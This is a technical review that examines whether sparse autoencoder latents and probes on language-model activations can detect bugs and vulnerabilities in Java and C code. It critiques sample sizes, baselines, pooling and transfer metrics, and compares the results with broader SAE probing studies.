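The fine-tuned classifiers, trained on thousands of labeled C functions, could not tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. In the May 2025 Java study, Melo and colleagues attempted a similar task with a few hundred examples and without changing the language model. They ran buggy and fixed Java functions through two small models, converted the activations into SAE latents, and trained a random forest on the latents that differed most between the two versions. Their best F1 was 0.89, and they report that this method outperformed three fine-tuned classifiers trained on the same kind of data.

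They present this as the first empirical evidence that SAEs can detect software bugs. They also describe the method as free of fine-tuning and task-specific supervision, which is true only of the language model and the SAEs, because the random forest learns from labels that mark each function as buggy or fixed.

### Three collections of Java bugs

The datasets come from research on automatic program repair, in which a tool tries to fix a buggy program. Defects4J contains 835 real bugs from 17 open-source Java projects. The newer GitBug-Java contains 199 bugs that developers fixed in 2023. HumanEval-Java is artificial, and its makers created it by inserting a bug into each of a set of correct solutions to short programming exercises. Melo and colleagues kept only bugs within a single function, and used both the buggy and the fixed version of each function.

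| Dataset | Single-function bugs | Snippets, buggy and fixed | Snippets in the 20% test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 488 | 976 | about 195 |
| HumanEval-Java | 162 | 324 | about 65 |
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 180 | 36 |

They split each dataset at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.

This data avoids two of BigVul's problems. Each Defects4J bug comes with at least one test that fails before the fix and passes after it, so wrong labels should be much rarer. Half of the snippets from every project are buggy and half are fixed, so a classifier gains nothing by recognizing a project's style. However, every fixed snippet is a function that recently had a bug. The data contains none of the ordinary functions that nobody had to repair, which make up most of the code in a real project.

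### From activations to a verdict

GPT-2 Small is a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, trained mainly on web pages. Gemma 2B is a newer and larger model from Google. Melo and colleagues used SAEs that others had trained. For GPT-2 Small they used a public set by Joseph Bloom, and for Gemma they used Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU SAEs from Google DeepMind. DeepMind built Gemma Scope for the Gemma 2 family, so the model is presumably the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which has 26 layers.

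The method has four steps, which they repeated for every layer:

1. Run both versions of each training function through the frozen model and convert the activations at that layer into latents.
2. For each latent, take the absolute difference between the buggy and the fixed version, and average it over all training pairs.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest averages and discard the rest.
4. Train a random forest on the remaining latents, with each training function appearing once as buggy and once as fixed.

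A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a snippet, such as whether latent 6111 is above 2.3, and then classifies the snippet as buggy or fixed. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random sample of the training snippets, and each test is chosen from a random selection of latents. The forest's prediction is the majority vote of its trees.

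The selection in step 2 ignores the direction of the change, so it can favour latents that react to any edit. But swapping the labels "buggy" and "fixed" would leave every average the same, so the selection can't pick a latent merely because it happens to match the labels in a small training set. A rule that did use the labels would find many such coincidences, because GPT-2 Small has 24,576 latents per layer and there are only 72 training pairs from GitBug-Java. The selection also doesn't adjust for scale, so a latent with large values everywhere can outrank one that is usually at zero and becomes slightly active only in buggy code.

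Steps 2 and 4 also use different information. The selection compares two versions of one function, but the forest classifies each snippet on its own. Suppose a latent falls from 3.1 to 2.4 when a programmer fixes one function and from 1.2 to 0.5 when they fix another. It falls by 0.7 both times, so it may well be selected, but no single threshold separates the buggy versions (3.1 and 1.2) from the fixed ones (2.4 and 0.5). For the forest to succeed, the selected latents must have similar values in different buggy functions, or the trees must combine several latents to compensate for the differences between functions.

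### The baselines

Melo and colleagues compared their forests with two kinds of baseline. The simpler kind uses TF-IDF, which represents a snippet as a vector of word frequencies, with less weight on words that are common across the dataset. They padded these vectors to 5,000 numbers and fed them to a random forest and to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a snippet according to the most similar snippets in the training data. They tried many settings for both, including 216 combinations for the random forest.

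The other kind is fine-tuning, applied to GraphCodeBERT, a model designed for code, and to two sizes of ModernBERT, a general text model, with 149 million and 395 million parameters. All three went through the training data 20 times in batches of 16 snippets. If each model trained on one dataset at a time, as the study's transfer tests imply, GitBug-Java provided 144 training snippets, enough for nine weight updates per pass and 180 in total. Large models often learn little from so few examples, so beating them here doesn't show that latents would still outperform them with the thousands of examples that Ding and colleagues had.

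Melo and colleagues kept the version of each fine-tuned model with the best validation accuracy, but they describe only a training set and a test set. If they also used the test set for validation, the fine-tuned models' scores are somewhat too high, and the advantage of the latents is larger than it appears.

### What the F1 scores imply about accuracy

Random forests trained on Gemma 2B's sparse latents had an F1 of 0.89 on GitBug-Java and 0.67 on HumanEval-Java. Forests trained on GPT-2 Small's latents had an F1 of 0.76 on Defects4J. Melo and colleagues report that the Gemma forests beat all baselines on every dataset in both F1 and accuracy.

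The HumanEval-Java score is about what flagging every snippet would give. Accuracy would show whether the forest did better than that, because flagging everything has an accuracy of only 50%. The paper plots accuracy beside F1 but discusses only F1 values in its text. For a balanced test set, F1 limits what the accuracy can be. If r is the recall, then

accuracy = 1 − r · (1/F1 − 1).

The recall can't exceed 1, and it can't be lower than F1 / (2 − F1), the value at which there are no false alarms. These two limits give the following ranges:

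| Dataset | Model | F1 | Possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | Gemma 2B | 0.89 | 88–90% |
| Defects4J | GPT-2 Small | 0.76 | 68–81% |
| HumanEval-Java | Gemma 2B | 0.67 | 50–75% |

The GitBug-Java and Defects4J scores are clearly better than a detector would get by flagging everything. The F1 on HumanEval-Java could come from anything between blind guessing and a fairly good detector.

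The order of the datasets may reflect how their bugs arose. In Defects4J and GitBug-Java, developers fixed real bugs, often by adding code such as a null check. In HumanEval-Java, people introduced bugs into correct code, so there is no particular reason for the fixed version to contain extra checks. A forest that had learned to associate extra checks with fixed code would do well on the first two datasets and poorly on the third.

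*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* reports similar evidence from a test of linear probes on pairs of vulnerable and patched C functions. The patched version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so always picking the shorter version as vulnerable ranked that share correctly. On the 125 pairs where the patch had removed code, the probes' median accuracy across 67 models was only 55%. Melo and colleagues didn't check for length in the Java study. Length is less useful to a classifier that judges one snippet at a time, but it could still affect the latents, especially if their values are summed over all tokens.

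### Four mistakes in 36 snippets

The headline F1 of 0.89 comes from the smallest dataset, GitBug-Java, whose test set has 18 buggy and 18 fixed snippets. To get that score, the random forest must have either missed two bugs and raised two false alarms, or missed one bug and raised three false alarms. Either way, it classified 32 of the 36 snippets correctly.

The 95% confidence interval for 32 correct out of 36 runs from 75% to 96%, and two more mistakes would have lowered the accuracy to 83%. Melo and colleagues write that Gemma 2B outperformed the other configurations on this dataset "by a significant margin". When two detectors are tested on the same snippets, a sign test finds a significant difference only if one is right on at least six snippets that the other gets wrong, even if the reverse never happens. Six snippets are 17% of this test set. Repeating the experiment with many random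 splits would have given a better estimate, but the paper describes only one split per dataset.

The choice of layer and k adds to the uncertainty. Melo and colleagues trained forests at every layer and for several values of k, and show each layer's F1 in a heat map. They don't explain how they chose the layer and k behind the headline scores, and don't mention using separate data to choose them. If they picked the ones with the best test result, part of the 0.89 is due to chance.

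A rough calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose the forest's true accuracy on GitBug-Java is 75% at each of Gemma's 26 layers. The chance of getting at least 32 of 36 snippets right is then about 3% at any one layer, and would be about 60% for at least one layer if errors at different layers were independent. Neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, though trying several values of k increases it again. The published score is therefore quite compatible with a true accuracy in the 70s or low 80s. Pure guessing would not explain it, because even the best of 26 guessing detectors would usually get only about 24 snippets right.

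Defects4J provides better evidence. Its test set has about 195 snippets, so the margin of error on the accuracy is six or seven percentage points. The best of 120 random-guessing detectors would typically reach about 59% accuracy, whereas an F1 of 0.76 implies an accuracy of at least 68%. The latents of GPT-2 Small therefore probably contain information about which version is buggy.

GPT-2 Small's strong result is a little suspicious, though, because the model is old, had little Java in its training data, and can hardly follow what a Java function does. Melo and colleagues take the result as a sign that simple models can capture fine-grained information. It may also mean that much of the task requires only shallow cues, such as whether a function contains a certain kind of check.

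### Pairs and pooling

The two versions of a function might have been separated, with one in the training set and the other in the test set. Melo and colleagues report splitting each dataset at random but don't specify whether they drew pairs or single snippets. Their selection formula averages over "training code pairs", which suggests that they kept pairs together. Lead author Rui Melo has made the study's code public in *SAE-Java-Bug-Detection*, under the username rufimelo99. According to the README, one script sets the training indices before later stages select latents and train classifiers. This makes it unlikely that the test data influenced the choice of latents, but it is unclear from the README whether an index refers to a pair or a snippet.

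If they split the data by snippet rather than by pair, about four in five test snippets would have their other version in the training set. Such a leak usually raises scores, but here it might lower them. The two versions are almost identical but have opposite labels, so a classifier that memorized its training data would match a test snippet to its other version and choose the wrong label. In the later C study, Melo and colleagues report that their treatment of pairs changed AUROC by 0.055 for last-token activations and 0.016 for mean activations. Their wording suggests that keeping pairs together gave the higher scores.

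So separated pairs probably wouldn't explain the 0.89, but they might have made the comparison unfair. They would hurt the nearest-neighbour baseline most, since the nearest neighbour of a test snippet would usually be its other version. A fine-tuned model that memorizes its 144 training snippets would have a similar problem. Separated pairs might hurt the forests on latents less, because the selection rule keeps exactly the latents that differ between versions.

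It is also unclear from the paper how activations are pooled. The method needs one vector per snippet, but the paper refers only to "the activation vector derived from a code snippet", which could come from a single token or be an average. The last token of a Java method is typically a closing brace in both versions, and its vector can reflect earlier code only as far as the model has carried that information forward. In the C study, the choice of pooling changed AUROC by 0.117, twice as much as the treatment of pairs did. Repeating the Java experiment would require finding this setting in the code or trying several.

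### Moving a detector to another dataset

Melo and colleagues also trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on another. They measured the result as a relative change in F1:

Δ = (F1 on the new dataset − F1 on the original dataset) / F1 on the original dataset.

They regard a value close to zero as a sign of robust features and a large negative value as a sign of overfitting. Their detectors were mostly competitive with the fine-tuned models and sometimes better, as in the move from HumanEval-Java to GitBug-Java. GPT-2 Small's latents lost more performance than the others when moved to HumanEval-Java, while Gemma's were more consistent. They conclude that Gemma's latents may capture higher-level properties of code that don't depend on the dataset.

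This measure has a serious flaw. A detector that learned nothing transferable might flag every snippet in the new dataset, for an F1 of 0.667. Here is what Δ would then be for the three scores above:

| Original dataset | F1 there | Δ if the detector flags everything elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 0.89 | −25% |
| Defects4J | 0.76 | −12% |
| HumanEval-Java | 0.67 | about 0% |

A detector trained on HumanEval-Java could show perfect transfer by flagging everything, and the only transfer that Melo and colleagues single out as a success starts from that dataset. The measure also favors weak detectors in general, since a low score on the original dataset has less room to fall. Accuracy or AUROC on the new dataset would have been more informative, because both fall to 50% for a detector that flags everything.

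### Latents 6111 and 1987

SAEs might be useful even without being more accurate if their latents show a reviewer why a function looks buggy. Melo and colleagues give two examples.

Latent 6111 belongs to GPT-2 Small. They show its activity on a method that builds the address of a PostgreSQL database. The buggy version always adds a slash after the port:

```java
url += "/";
if (!StringUtils.isNullOrEmpty(dbname)) {
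    url += dbname;
}
```

The fixed version adds the slash only together with a name:

```java
if (!StringUtils.isNullOrEmpty(dbname)) {
    url += "/" + dbname;
}
```

The latent is more active around the operations that join pieces of the address. Melo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that GPT-2 Small can locate code associated with security risks.

This reading goes well beyond the example. The fixed version joins the same pieces of text, so a latent that responds to joining strings would be active there too. The versions differ in whether they add the slash inside or outside the `if` block. To show that latent 6111 represents the bug, one would have to compare its activity on both versions, and then on many harmless functions that build strings. An alert based on a string-joining latent would show a reviewer where the method builds its address, which is already obvious from the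 code.

Latent 1987 comes from the first layer of Gemma 2B (layer 0). Melo and colleagues illustrate it with a method that builds a string literal and chooses its quotation marks according to a condition, which they say may introduce inconsistencies. The latent is active on tokens in the conditional logic. After a single layer, a token's vector still depends mostly on the token itself and nearby text, so the latent may simply respond to the syntax of conditions. That could help a random forest if fixes tend to add or change conditions, but correct code also contains many conditions.

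At layer 0, a few latents accounted for most of the random forest's decisions in Gemma 2B, while importance was spread over more latents in GPT-2 Small. Melo and colleagues infer that Gemma represents the meaning of code more compactly in its early layers. But a forest that relies on a few layer 0 latents may depend on the presence of particular tokens. A word-count model can use that information too, although a sparse dictionary may make it easier to learn from a small training set.

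In their discussion, they warn that predictive latents may reflect token statistics or biases of the model's architecture, partly because other researchers have found latents that look just as interpretable in SAEs trained on random networks. They also warn that classifying code only as buggy or safe may overstate how closely the latents match the concept of a bug. They suggest a stronger test that distinguishes types of flaw, such as buffer overflows and injection flaws.

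By May 2026, rufimelo99 had rewritten the repository's README to describe a follow-up study by the same researchers on 2,493 pairs of vulnerable and secure code in 14 programming languages. Latent 1797 looked promising in that study but turned out to detect the programming language. Probes for vulnerability reached an AUROC of at most 0.65. The study used a different model and covered security flaws, so it doesn't refute the Java result, but it makes 0.89 look less typical.

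### Comparisons without sparsity

The experiment combines a frozen language model, an SAE and a random forest, and a good score could come from any of them. The TF-IDF baseline also uses a random forest but has no language model, so it helps show what the language model contributes. No baseline keeps the language model and removes the SAE, so the experiment doesn't isolate the SAE's contribution.

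Melo and colleagues didn't compare the latents with the obvious baseline, a logistic regression or random forest trained directly on the activations. They do cite Kantamneni and colleagues, who argue that researchers should test SAEs against existing baselines on practical tasks. The baseline would have taken less compute than the published method, because GPT-2 Small has only 768 numbers per token at each layer, compared with 24,576 latents. If it had matched the latents, the gain over fine-tuning would be due to the frozen model's activations. If it had done worse, that would be some evidence that the sparse dictionary makes the relevant information easier to learn from a few hundred examples.

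Simple measurements of the code are also missing. Weissberg and colleagues used 23 code metrics to match the performance of fine-tuned models on PrimeVul. Computing the same metrics for 740 pairs of Java functions would take little time and would show how well the number of conditions, return statements or lines predicts which snippets are fixed.

Melo and colleagues present their method partly as a way to reduce the false alarms of static analyzers, but they did not test any analyzers. An analyzer would probably miss most of these bugs, because many are errors in a program's own logic that break no general rule. Its false positive rate on the fixed versions would still have been a useful comparison. The random forest raised two false alarms on 18 fixed snippets, a rate of 11%. If it kept that rate and its recall of 89% in a project where 3% of functions have a bug, about four in five of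 its alarms would be false.

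## Sparse latents against ordinary probes on general text tasks

The Java study did not compare latents with raw activations, but Kantamneni and colleagues did so on 113 datasets of ordinary text. They found that SAE probes (classifiers trained on latents) had no consistent advantage over probes trained on raw activations.

### 113 datasets and five baselines

In each dataset, the task is to answer a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions range from easy, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. In three datasets, the question is whether a snippet is in C, Python or HTML, but no dataset concerns bugs or security.

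Kantamneni and colleagues ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B and took the last token's activations at layer 20, where ordinary probes worked best. They trained five kinds of classifier on these activations, trying ten settings for each: logistic regression, logistic regression on the directions of greatest variance, nearest neighbors, an ensemble of decision trees and a small neural network.

The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the top 16 or 128 latents of Gemma Scope SAEs, which had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. Dictionary size made little difference, but accuracy rose when more latents were active on each token and when the probe used more of them.

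### What SAE probes add to a toolbox

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who already has the five ordinary methods would gain anything from SAE probes. They call the test a "quiver of arrows", and it has four steps:

1. Train every ordinary classifier on a dataset and score each one on validation data.
2. Choose the one with the best validation AUROC and record its AUROC on separate test data.
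3. Repeat the choice with SAE probes among the candidates.
4. Subtract the first test score from the second.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. The average test score was slightly lower when SAE probes were among the candidates. Results were much the same for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B.

This test is fairer than comparing one SAE probe with one baseline, because a single baseline may be weak. It also doesn't use test data to choose the classifier, whereas the Java study may have. SAE probes can also improve the result even if they are only occasionally useful. They could lose on 100 datasets and still raise the average, as long as validation data showed when to use them.

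The test has a small bias against SAEs, since every extra candidate is another chance for a poor classifier to score best on validation by luck. But SAE probes also did worse on average than the baselines when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them directly.

### Four harder conditions

An ordinary probe easily finds the right direction when clean data is plentiful. Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to help more when data was poor, because a probe that chooses among meaningful concepts should need less data. They tested four kinds of poor data, each with a counterpart in vulnerability data.

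| Condition | Test on text | Vulnerability data |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training texts | 72 to 390 training pairs in the Java study |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive | About 3% vulnerable in PrimeVul |
| Wrong labels | Up to 50% flipped at random | 20 to 71% wrong, following the labeling rule |
| Shifted test data | Translated or reworded texts | Newer code and unfamiliar projects |

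SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of the four conditions. The researchers used the toolbox test for the first two. Validation data would have been misleading for the other two, so they compared one SAE probe with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better on average.

The evidence is weaker in two places. With only a handful of training examples, many classifiers had perfect validation scores, so choosing among them was close to arbitrary, and the researchers broke ties in favor of SAE probes. For the shifted data, they used an SAE with relatively few active latents because descriptions of its latents were available, although they had found that such SAEs make worse probes.

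Latent 122774 is active on mentions of living rooms, and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, one of the shifted datasets, its AUROC was 0.64 because the latent is not active on the French phrase. A latent for a missing length check in C might similarly fail on code that uses a project's own copying function.

The imbalance test also differs from vulnerability detection in that it varied the mix of classes in the training data, whereas someone with few vulnerable functions can usually collect thousands of safe ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) tested that situation with spam. It trained probes on 1 to 10 spam emails and either an equal number of legitimate emails or 1,750. The extra legitimate emails raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by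 0.045, but they made no difference when there were 50 to 150 spam emails. An SAE with 262,000 latents did worse than one with 16,000.

Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only emails that the model classified correctly when prompted. Models asked about vulnerabilities often do little better than guessing, so a few vulnerable functions may not be enough to train a reliable probe. None of these text experiments used pairs as similar as a vulnerable function and its fixed version.

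### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

An Anthropic team had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a biology task. They used max pooling for both the latents and the baseline's raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max pooling works poorly for raw activations on text, perhaps because a single coordinate seldom means anything by itself.

They therefore tested a better baseline, an attention probe. It learns one vector q that decides how much weight each token receives and another vector v that reads the activations:

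score = Σₜ αₜ (xₜ · v), where α = softmax(x₁ · q, x₂ · q, …).

Here xₜ is the activation vector of token t, and the softmax turns the values xₜ · q into positive weights that add up to 1.

SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets when both used only the last token. The share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes pooled over all tokens and the baselines still used only the last one. It fell to 8.7% when the baselines included attention probes, which also read all tokens. More than half of the apparent gain from latents therefore came from giving only the SAE probes access to the whole text. The best pooling method also depends on the task. For Wiryadi's probes on code, max pooling of raw activations mostly worked best.

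### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a March 2025 post by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested whether SAE probes generalize better than ordinary probes to unfamiliar data. The team had worked extensively on SAEs and expected a probe limited to a few meaningful latents to learn fewer spurious correlations.

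The task was to detect requests with harmful intent. The training data combined harmful and harmless requests from two public datasets. Some of the harmful requests included jailbreaks, which are text meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmful-looking requests were made innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The shifted test set had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with two jailbreaks and two ways of making requests innocent that were absent from training.

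A linear probe on the activations had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted set. No single latent could fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on the shifted set, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

After this and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority. The 0.999 means that the activations contain a very clear signal of harmful intent. The signal for vulnerabilities is much fainter, so this experiment is weak evidence of how vulnerability probes would do on unfamiliar code.

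### Shortcuts in the data

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a fault in their data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests was active on question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the main experiment. This cleaning also helped the linear probe, so its 0.999 is partly due to the SAEs.

Kantamneni and colleagues found similar shortcuts. On a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent for punctuation had an AUROC of 0.82 because the AI-written texts more often ended in a period. Another latent had an AUROC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic datasets, apparently because it responded to text length. A latent that responds to length could also seem to detect vulnerabilities, since fixes usually make a function longer.

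An ordinary probe can also reveal a shortcut. When the researchers ran their logistic regression for detecting AI-written text on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too gave its highest scores to punctuation. The advantage of latents here is convenience, because public websites already list descriptions and examples for many of them.

Latents may be more useful where labels are wrong. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, three language models voting together disagreed with 25% of the labels. Measured against the corrected labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text was about as accurate overall as logistic regression trained on the original labels, and considerably more accurate on the mislabeled sentences. A classifier with hundreds of adjustable weights can learn the labelers' habits, which a single latent can hardly do. This resistance to labeling errors would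 be useful on BigVul, where the labeling rule causes most of the errors, but only if the SAE has a suitable latent.

### Why a probe on latents can lose

Latents are computed from the activations, so they can't contain more information, and they usually contain less. Let x be an activation vector and x̂ the SAE's reconstruction, c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ. A linear probe's score then splits into two parts:

w · x + b = [b + w · c + Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)] + w · (x − x̂).

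A probe on all latents can reproduce the bracketed part by giving latent i the weight w · dᵢ. The last term depends on the reconstruction error, which the latents leave out. Smith and colleagues measured the effect of this omission by training a linear probe on x̂ instead of x. Performance fell by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the shifted set.

Variance explained, the usual measure of reconstruction, can hide a large error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Qwen 2.5 7B that explained 99.96% of the variance. But a few huge activations put almost all of the variance in one direction, which any SAE reconstructs well. The SAEs missed 33% of the variance in all other directions, and a faint signal about code security could easily be in the part they missed.

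Selecting only k latents removes more of the sum. A sparse probe loses nothing from this if the concept corresponds to one latent, but if w · dᵢ is small and nonzero for a thousand latents, the best 128 carry only part of the signal.

The SAE may also have failed to learn the right direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Missing length checks are rare in ordinary training text, so an SAE may well have no latent for them.

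*SynthSAEBench* (2026), another test on artificial data, compares latents with labeled probes. Logistic regression on the activations detected the known features with an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Smith and colleagues had wondered whether harmful intent was not one of the model's own concepts. A missing concept cannot explain the gap here, because every target in the artificial data is a true feature by construction.

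Even a latent with a clear meaning may miss many cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated a latent. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts. Latents from larger dictionaries were, on average, active on a smaller share of the new texts. One known cause of missed cases is that the training penalty on activity favors replacing a general latent with a specialized one. For example, a latent for mathematics may stay at zero on algebra because a separate algebra latent is already active.

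### A success on personal data

SAE probes did outperform ordinary probes in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire, an interpretability company, worked with the Japanese internet company Rakuten to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to an AI agent. For privacy reasons, they trained the detectors only on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

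The SAE probe, a random forest on latents from Llama 3.1 8B, kept more of its recall on real messages than probes on activations, including attention probes. Its F1 was 96%, compared with 51% for prompting the same model directly. DeBERTa, a smaller fine-tuned model, matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial matches counted.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why these results differ from earlier ones. The shift from synthetic to real data was probably larger, the SAE had a smaller dictionary relative to the model, and the task was to classify single tokens. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama supports poorly. On English text like the training data, activation probes did better.

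The SAE probe also did better when some training labels were wrong, but those labels only mixed up one kind of personal data with another. In vulnerability data, wrong labels mix up the two classes the detector has to separate. A vulnerability detector trained on artificial programs does face a large shift when applied to real ones. But a name or phone number is usually visible in a few tokens, while a vulnerability may depend on a missing check.

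*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that such positive and negative results needn't contradict each other, because the studies differ in pooling, classifiers, baselines and latents.

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to the DeepMind team's reading of its result, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce better sparse probes. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people remove latents they recognize as irrelevant. A DeepMind researcher replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that such a large one implied that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

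Newer methods have brought sparse probes closer to ordinary probes, but not clearly ahead of them. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs and found that newer ones did slightly better, though the improvement was not statistically significant. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests DL-FISTA, which searches for a good sparse code for each input instead of computing it in one step. On eight text datasets, the standard SAE never beat a probe on raw activations. DL-FISTA was on average 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the raw probe and 1.2 points more accurate than the standard SAE.

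### Readable latents from random networks

A latent with a clear description may not reflect anything the language model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Another language model then described each latent and used the description to predict where it would be active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

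Latents in random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network could thus produce a latent that responds to the token `if` and can be described accurately. The Java study's latent 1987, from Gemma's first layer, may be little more than such a latent.

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a real language model but fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder's directions close to their random starting points. These SAEs nearly matched normal ones in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in probing accuracy (0.69 against 0.72). The mildest restriction still allowed some learning, because a direction could move until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8. Even so, a decent probe score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's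 own concepts.

### Different seeds, different latents

SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that two SAEs trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their latents. Delisle and Tan used a looser standard, counting a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent in another SAE. Across ten models, 44 to 68% of latents met this standard.

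The latents that mattered most to the model's predictions were often the least stable. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second SAE. Delisle and Tan trace this to the direction with huge activations, which each SAE reconstructs from a different set of latents. In the affected models, removing that direction before training raised the proportion of the top 50 latents that were shared to between 73% and 99.5%, but hardly changed the proportion shared across the whole dictionary. SAEs trained with the standard penalty on the size of latent activations largely avoided the problem, as did most of those trained on Gemma 2.

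SAE latents with matching directions can still have different effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) compares the effect of removing a latent from an image model with the effect of removing its closest match from another SAE. The effects were nearly the same for 12 to 70% of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

Probing accuracy is much more stable than the latents. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. With 5 million tokens, accuracy was already close to that of the largest run, but only 2% of latents had a strict match in the largest run, compared with 29% with 50 million tokens. They also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that unstable latents carry little predictive signal and that groups of them cover the same subspaces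 in every run. Vulnerability detectors built on two different SAEs could therefore be equally accurate but give a reviewer different latents as the explanation for the same alarm.

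## A sparse autoencoder trained with vulnerability labels

An SAE trained only to reconstruct activations may have no latent for a missing length check. In April 2026, Shan and colleagues tried to solve this problem with SAGE (Signal-Amplified Guided Embeddings), which uses vulnerability labels in the SAE's training. They also made the comparison that the Java study left out, testing fine-tuning, a linear probe, an unsupervised SAE and the label-guided SAE on the same four language models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

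SAGE had by far the best scores on BigVul. Its lead on PrimeVul was smaller and depended on the metric. On PreciseBugs, a dataset of bugs in many programming languages, it did only slightly better than guessing.

### The size of the vulnerability direction

Shan and colleagues start from a diagnosis they call signal submersion. They argue that a language model's activations do contain information about vulnerabilities, but that in deep layers this signal is tiny compared with everything else. To measure it, they average the activations at one layer over all functions, which gives a vector s. They then subtract the average for safe functions from the average for vulnerable ones, which gives a vector v. The activation of any function x is then

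h(x) = s + α(x) v + r(x), where α(x) = (h(x) − s) · v / ‖v‖².

Here α(x) is the function's position along the vulnerability direction v, and r(x) is the remainder. In deep layers, v was less than 5% as long as s.

This ratio is weak evidence of a problem, because s is the same for every function and a linear probe can cancel it with the constant b. The spread of the functions along v matters more. Suppose s has length 100 and v has length 4, so the ratio is 4%. The two classes hardly overlap if functions of the same class typically differ by 1 along v, but they overlap almost completely if those functions differ by 20. A few huge activations, like those Delisle and Tan found in Qwen 2.5 7B, could also make s very long without making the classes harder to separate.

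A second measure, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), does take the spread into account. It uses each function's projection onto v:

SNR = (mean for vulnerable − mean for safe)² / (variance for vulnerable + variance for safe).

The SNR peaked in intermediate layers. On BigVul, CodeLlama-7B gave the best detection results at layers 4 to 8 of its 32 layers. These results support reading intermediate layers more strongly than the 5% figure does. *DeepGuard* (2026), a paper on making language models write safer code, reports a similar pattern in four of five models, with peaks between 26% and 71% of the model's depth. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the signal was strongest at the final layer. Shan and colleagues also tested that model, but found that its signal declined in the deep layers, so the best layer may depend on the data or on how the signal is measured.

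The SNR of SAGE's latents was up to 12.7 times that of the original model's best layer. The maximum was for CodeLlama-7B on PreciseBugs, where detection was poor. If the projections onto v are normally distributed, AUROC along v equals Φ(√SNR), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A gain of about that size, from an SNR of 0.002 to 0.025, would raise AUROC only from 0.52 to 0.56.

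### Three terms in one loss

SAGE takes the last token's activation vector h from one layer of the frozen language model. The encoder computes a value uᵢ for each latent, and the JumpReLU function compares it with a learned threshold θᵢ:

zᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise.

Training minimizes

‖h − Dz‖² + λ · (1/m) Σᵢ σ((uᵢ − θᵢ) / τ) + γ · L_class,

where D is the decoder's matrix and m is the number of latents.

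Minimizing the reconstruction error, ‖h − Dz‖², makes the latents retain information about the language model's activations. Without this term, the encoder could discard everything that doesn't help predict the labels.

The middle term approximates the share of active latents. An exact count has no useful gradient because each latent's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold. The sigmoid function σ replaces the jump with a smooth curve that is near 0 well below the threshold and near 1 well above it. The constant τ controls how steep the curve is, and this term's weight λ is 0.5.

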